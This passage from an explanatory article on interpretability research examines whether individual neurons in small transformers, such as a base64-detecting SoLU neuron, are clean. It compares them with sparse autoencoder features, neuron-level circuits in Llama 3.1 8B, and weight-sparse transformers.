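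The result depends on how common the features are. If A made up half the text and the other three a sixth each, a neuron that fired only on A would give a loss of 0.55, against 0.61 for one that fired on A and B, so the clean neuron would be better. In this toy setting, the best neuron is the one that divides the text most evenly. A neuron that fires only on a feature as rare as base64 does poorly because it gives the model little information most of the time.

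Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model's neurons fully clean, and Anthropic turned to extracting features from ordinary models after training. More recent work suggests that sparsity can still help a lot. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active could fire at any token. An AI model described each of 100 neurons from the examples that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron fired on new examples. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss, 67 per cent for one with the same number of neurons, and 50 per cent for guessing.

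These neurons are clearly easier to describe, though 87 per cent leaves room for some mixing. The test also drew its firing examples in proportion to activation strength, so it gives less evidence about weak firing. The model had a very wide layer and handled a narrow kind of text. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to the hidden states, with more varied text, and reported more specialised units but worse predictions. In its 24-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.8 to 15.0.

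### What this means for the reported neurons

The argument from loss is about what training tends to favour, so it doesn't show that the base64 neuron responds to anything besides base64. But it means we can't assume the neuron is clean just because it comes from a SoLU model. Elhage and colleagues published their before-and-after comparison only for the "left" and "right" neuron, so we still don't know what weakly activates the base64, hexadecimal, all-capitals and number neurons.

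The base64 neuron's logit weights are weak evidence against an unrelated second role. The neuron has only one output vector, so it pushes the model's predictions towards mixed-case gibberish whenever it fires. If it also fired weakly on recipes, it would make the predictions there slightly worse unless other neurons cancelled the effect. A second role is still possible, because a model that uses superposition has to cancel small errors of this kind all the time.

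Nanda cautiously takes the paper's neurons as evidence of features important enough for the model to devote some parameters to, even if none of those features has a whole neuron to itself. A researcher could test this for a base64 neuron in solu-1l by collecting examples that weakly activate it before and after the LayerNorm, then sorting them without knowing which group each came from.

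## What later studies found about the base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals detectors

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also found base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals detectors in an ordinary one-layer transformer. They trained the model, which had 512 neurons, on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. Its activation function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to divide the neurons' activations into features.

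### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token, the activations of the 512 neurons form a vector *x*. The autoencoder rewrites *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. It first computes how strongly each feature *i* is present:

*f*_i = ReLU(*e*_i · (*x* − *b*) + *c*_i)

It then rebuilds the vector from the features:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*_1 *d*_1 + *f*_2 *d*_2 + …

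Here *e*_i is the vector that detects the feature, *d*_i is the feature's direction, which always has length 1, and *b* and *c*_i are constants. Training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*_1 + *f*_2 + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature activation, so most features end up at zero on most tokens.

A feature can emerge without a neuron of its own. Suppose neuron 1 fires on recipes, neuron 2 fires on legal text, and both fire on base64, always with an activation of 1. With one feature per neuron, the autoencoder needs two features at strength 1 to rebuild the base64 vector (1, 1), for a penalty of 2λ. A third feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild the vector alone at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a separate feature for base64.

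A feature's logit weights are the sum of the neurons' logit weights, weighted by the entries of *d*_i. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions. So if a feature that fires on base64 also raises the logits of base64 tokens, that is evidence that the model uses the feature.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In their notation, A/1/2357 is feature 2357 of dictionary 1 for model A. They also trained a model B, which differs from A only in its random seed.

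### The three matches

In the 512-feature dictionary, Bricken and colleagues matched A/0/45 to the SoLU base64 neuron, A/0/119 to the hexadecimal neuron and A/0/317 to the all-capitals neuron. They based these informal matches on the features' resemblance to the earlier neurons, and reported no measurement of how closely each feature's firing matches its neuron's on the same text.

Of the three detectors, "Towards Monosemanticity" analyses only the base64 one in detail. Most of its numbers for base64 are for A/1/2357, a feature from a dictionary of 4,096. The feature fires mainly on letters in base64 strings and raises the logits of base64 fragments, as the original neuron does. The size of the increase varies between fragments, because many also occur outside base64. For example, "fr" is a common abbreviation for French, so the model may already give it a fairly high probability.

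To check what the feature responds to, the team built a simple test for base64. It compares two probabilities for a string, one assuming that each character was drawn at random from the 64 base64 characters, and the other based on how common the string's tokens are in the training data. A two-character fragment such as "zf" has a probability of 1 in 4,096 in random base64. If "zf" made up one token in a million in the training data, it would be about 240 times as likely in random base64 as in the training data overall. The token "the" has a probability of 1 in 262,144 in random base64, so if it made up one token in 2,000 in the training data, it would be about 130 times less likely in random base64.

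The feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.38 with this test, compared with 0.74 for an Arabic script feature and 0.8 for a DNA sequence feature. Bricken and colleagues mostly blame the test for being too broad. Every character in a hexadecimal string is also a base64 character, so "3f" passes as easily as "zf", but the model has another feature, A/1/3817, for hexadecimal. This explanation is plausible, and would be easy to check by leaving hexadecimal strings out of the calculation. The feature also misses some real base64, since it tends not to fire on single digits.

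The feature has a close match in model B, with a correlation of 0.85 between their activations. The best match in model B has a correlation of 0.72 for a typical feature in this dictionary and 0.46 for a typical neuron. Since the two models share their architecture and training data, the match mainly shows that the base64 feature isn't an accident of one training run. The feature's resemblance to the SoLU neuron suggests that it also appears in quite different models, though this evidence is less exact.

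No neuron in model A does the same job. The neuron whose activations best match the feature has a correlation of only 0.18 with it. That neuron fires on base64, but also on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs, and it raises the logits of other tokens, such as filename endings, more than those of base64 tokens. One model can thus have a neuron devoted largely to detecting base64, while another spreads the detector over many neurons. SoLU's designers would have expected this difference, but the two models also differ in their training data, so the activation function may not be the only reason.

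The team also published example passages, logit weights and ablation results for the hexadecimal and all-capitals features, but no comparable analysis. More than one feature seems to respond to capital letters, even in the smallest dictionary. Another feature, A/0/207, fires on the capitalised parts of variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, alternating with a feature for underscores.

### One base64 feature becomes three

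The 512-feature dictionary has one feature for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and a 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Feature A/1/2357 fires preferentially on letters, and another feature, A/1/2364, fires on single digits. The two raise largely the same logits, except that the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. This is surprising at first, because a digit in a random string should not help predict the next character.

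The reason is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It merges neighbouring digits, so it would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If "8" is a token on its own, the next character is not a digit. In random base64, the next character would otherwise be a digit 10 times in 64. Ruling digits out makes each of the other 54 characters about 19 per cent more likely, which is a small but reliable improvement in prediction. A single base64 feature can't rule out digits only after a digit token, because its logit weights are the same whenever it fires.

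The third feature, A/1/1544, seemed to fire on some base64 strings and not others for no obvious reason. The clue was that it responds particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg". Base64 turns every three bytes, or 24 bits, into four characters of six bits each. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces regroup as 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g. "ICAgICAg" therefore encodes six spaces in a row, as in indented code.

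This suggested that the feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text in ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation. The team decoded the passages that activated each of the three features most strongly, and only those for A/1/1544 contained stretches of readable ASCII. The team had to choose where to start decoding, since a passage may begin partway through a group of four characters, but this choice was very unlikely to produce long readable stretches by chance. Sixteen random base64 characters decode to twelve random bytes, and the chance that all twelve are printable ASCII characters is about seven in a million.

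Someone looking for a base64 neuron would probably not have thought to test for this. The original SoLU neuron could respond to all three cases or mainly to one, and the published examples don't show which. A simple way to find out would be to test a similar neuron in solu-1l on random base64, base64-encoded English, and single digits within each.

Splitting also makes it hard to say how many base64 features the model really has. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is some ideal set of features, and that a small dictionary summarises groups of similar ones. They also consider that the penalty on activation may encourage needlessly narrow features. The digit feature is probably more than a product of the penalty, since it changes the predictions in a way that makes sense. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting among the failure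 modes of sparse autoencoders, along with features that change from one random seed to another.

### Missing steps and missing neurons

Bricken and colleagues ran the model on data to find which text activates the base64 feature, and measured the feature's effects with logit weights and ablation. They did not trace what activates it back through the attention heads. In their discussion of future work, they suggest that attention heads may have their own form of superposition, which would make this tracing harder.

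The method for neurons should still work in part. At a given token, some of the ReLU neurons are active and the rest output zero. If we hold the set of active neurons fixed, the input to the feature's own ReLU is a constant plus the dot product of the normalised residual stream with a single vector, which is a weighted sum of the active neurons' input vectors. A researcher could then split this input into contributions from the current token and from each attention head, as for a single neuron. But the vector changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, so one list of tokens per head would no longer be enough.

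Even a complete trace would explain a base64 detector in Anthropic's ReLU model, but not the base64 neuron in its SoLU model. No later work appears to describe the neuron for a number followed by a comma, and no work appears to fully explain any neuron in solu-1l or gelu-1l, from input text to logits.

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the most systematic study of SoLU neurons, automatically described every neuron in a larger model, with six layers and 3,072 neurons per layer. For each neuron, the program started with ten passages that activated it strongly. It cut each passage down to the shortest piece that still produced at least half the activation, then replaced the remaining tokens one at a time to see which mattered. It then used a small language model to suggest substitutes for the important tokens, and kept those that still activated the neuron. From these it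 built a graph of token patterns, such as "except" after certain other words, that can predict when the neuron will fire on new text.

They tested the graphs on ten more strongly activating passages per neuron, counting a neuron as firing if it reached half its maximum activation. The average F1 score was 0.68 in the first layer, which is the relevant one for one-layer models, and fell to 0.37 in the last. A simple list of tokens that had activated the neuron before scored 0.53 in the first layer. But the test provides little information about weak firing, and the method would probably do badly on a base64 neuron because it matches exact tokens, and most tokens in a new base64 string won't have appeared in the first ten passages.

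### Are neurons the right unit?

The study of the ReLU model gives the strongest evidence for preferring features to neurons. Adam Jermyn, one of its authors, rated a random sample of both without knowing which was which. To avoid the SoLU survey's reliance on the strongest examples, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range of activation into eleven equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, giving each up to 14 points for how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well the examples and the logit weights fitted it. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

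This difference is very large, even considering that the only rater helped write the paper. We can't infer from it how SoLU neurons would score, because all the neurons came from the ReLU model. The features are also incomplete. When the team replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's version, the model lost 21 per cent of the benefit of its MLP block.

Features also scored higher than neurons in automated ratings, but this evidence is less convincing. The AI model Claude wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict activations on new text. Features from a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights got a higher median score than the real features. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on just one token, which makes them easy to describe but not very informative about what the model has learned. The human ratings were higher for the real features than for the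 shuffled ones.

Nanda repeated the core of the study on his one-layer GELU model and also found many interpretable features. A single neuron explained only about 4 per cent of the features well, two to ten neurons explained another 4 per cent, and the other 92 per cent were spread across more neurons. But more than half of the features in his dictionary belonged to a group that almost never fired and that he couldn't interpret. If his percentages include this group, and all of it falls in the 92 per cent, then the share of useful features that line up with ten or fewer neurons is at least twice as high.

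More recent work makes a better case for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how many units are needed to explain Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The model has 32 layers and about 459,000 neurons. The study used four sentence types, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the important units and 40 for testing them.

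A good set of units has to pass two tests. If the researchers fix all the other units at their average activations, the model should still rank the right verb above the wrong one. If they fix only the chosen units this way, it should no longer do so. About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly, as did a similar number of sparse autoencoder features.

Neurons had looked worse before partly because many earlier comparisons counted the entries of the MLP block's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block instead, which made the sets about 100 times smaller. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role that the entries of the output vector lack. A better method of estimating each unit's importance closed the rest of the gap.

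They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning down the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

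These results don't contradict Jermyn's ratings. A neuron can matter for verb agreement and also respond to several unrelated things in other text, so the neurons in a small set don't necessarily respond to only one thing each. The autoencoders in this comparison were also trained on the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the neurons' activations. But the results do weaken the argument that researchers must use units other than neurons to get a short explanation of what a model does. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete set still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

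### Models with few connections

A third option is to train models whose neurons are easier to trace. SoLU tries to limit how many neurons fire at once, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes it harder for one neuron to serve many purposes. The earlier argument that sparsity is not enough was about sparse activations, so it doesn't directly apply to sparse weights.

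The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15. The parts that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the parts that remained in ordinary models with similar overall loss.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The mechanism has nine connections between 12 nodes, which include neurons and the dimensions they read and write. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. This is close to what Nanda wanted for a one-layer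 neuron, since it traces the computation from the tokens through individual weights to the logits.

The team used another of their explanations to predict an error. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A base64 neuron that averages evidence over the surrounding text might have a similar weakness and fail to activate on a short string after a long English passage.

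The method's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found that some nodes still had several functions, especially in the more complex tasks. They explained three mechanisms by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how far this readability extends beyond chosen tasks. They removed one MLP weight at a time, noted where the predictions changed, and had an AI model write a short Python rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect on new text while applying to no more than half of all tokens. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues had rules that passed reliably, compared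 with 0.4 per cent in the ordinary model Pythia 70M. Among weights with a larger effect, the share was about a quarter.
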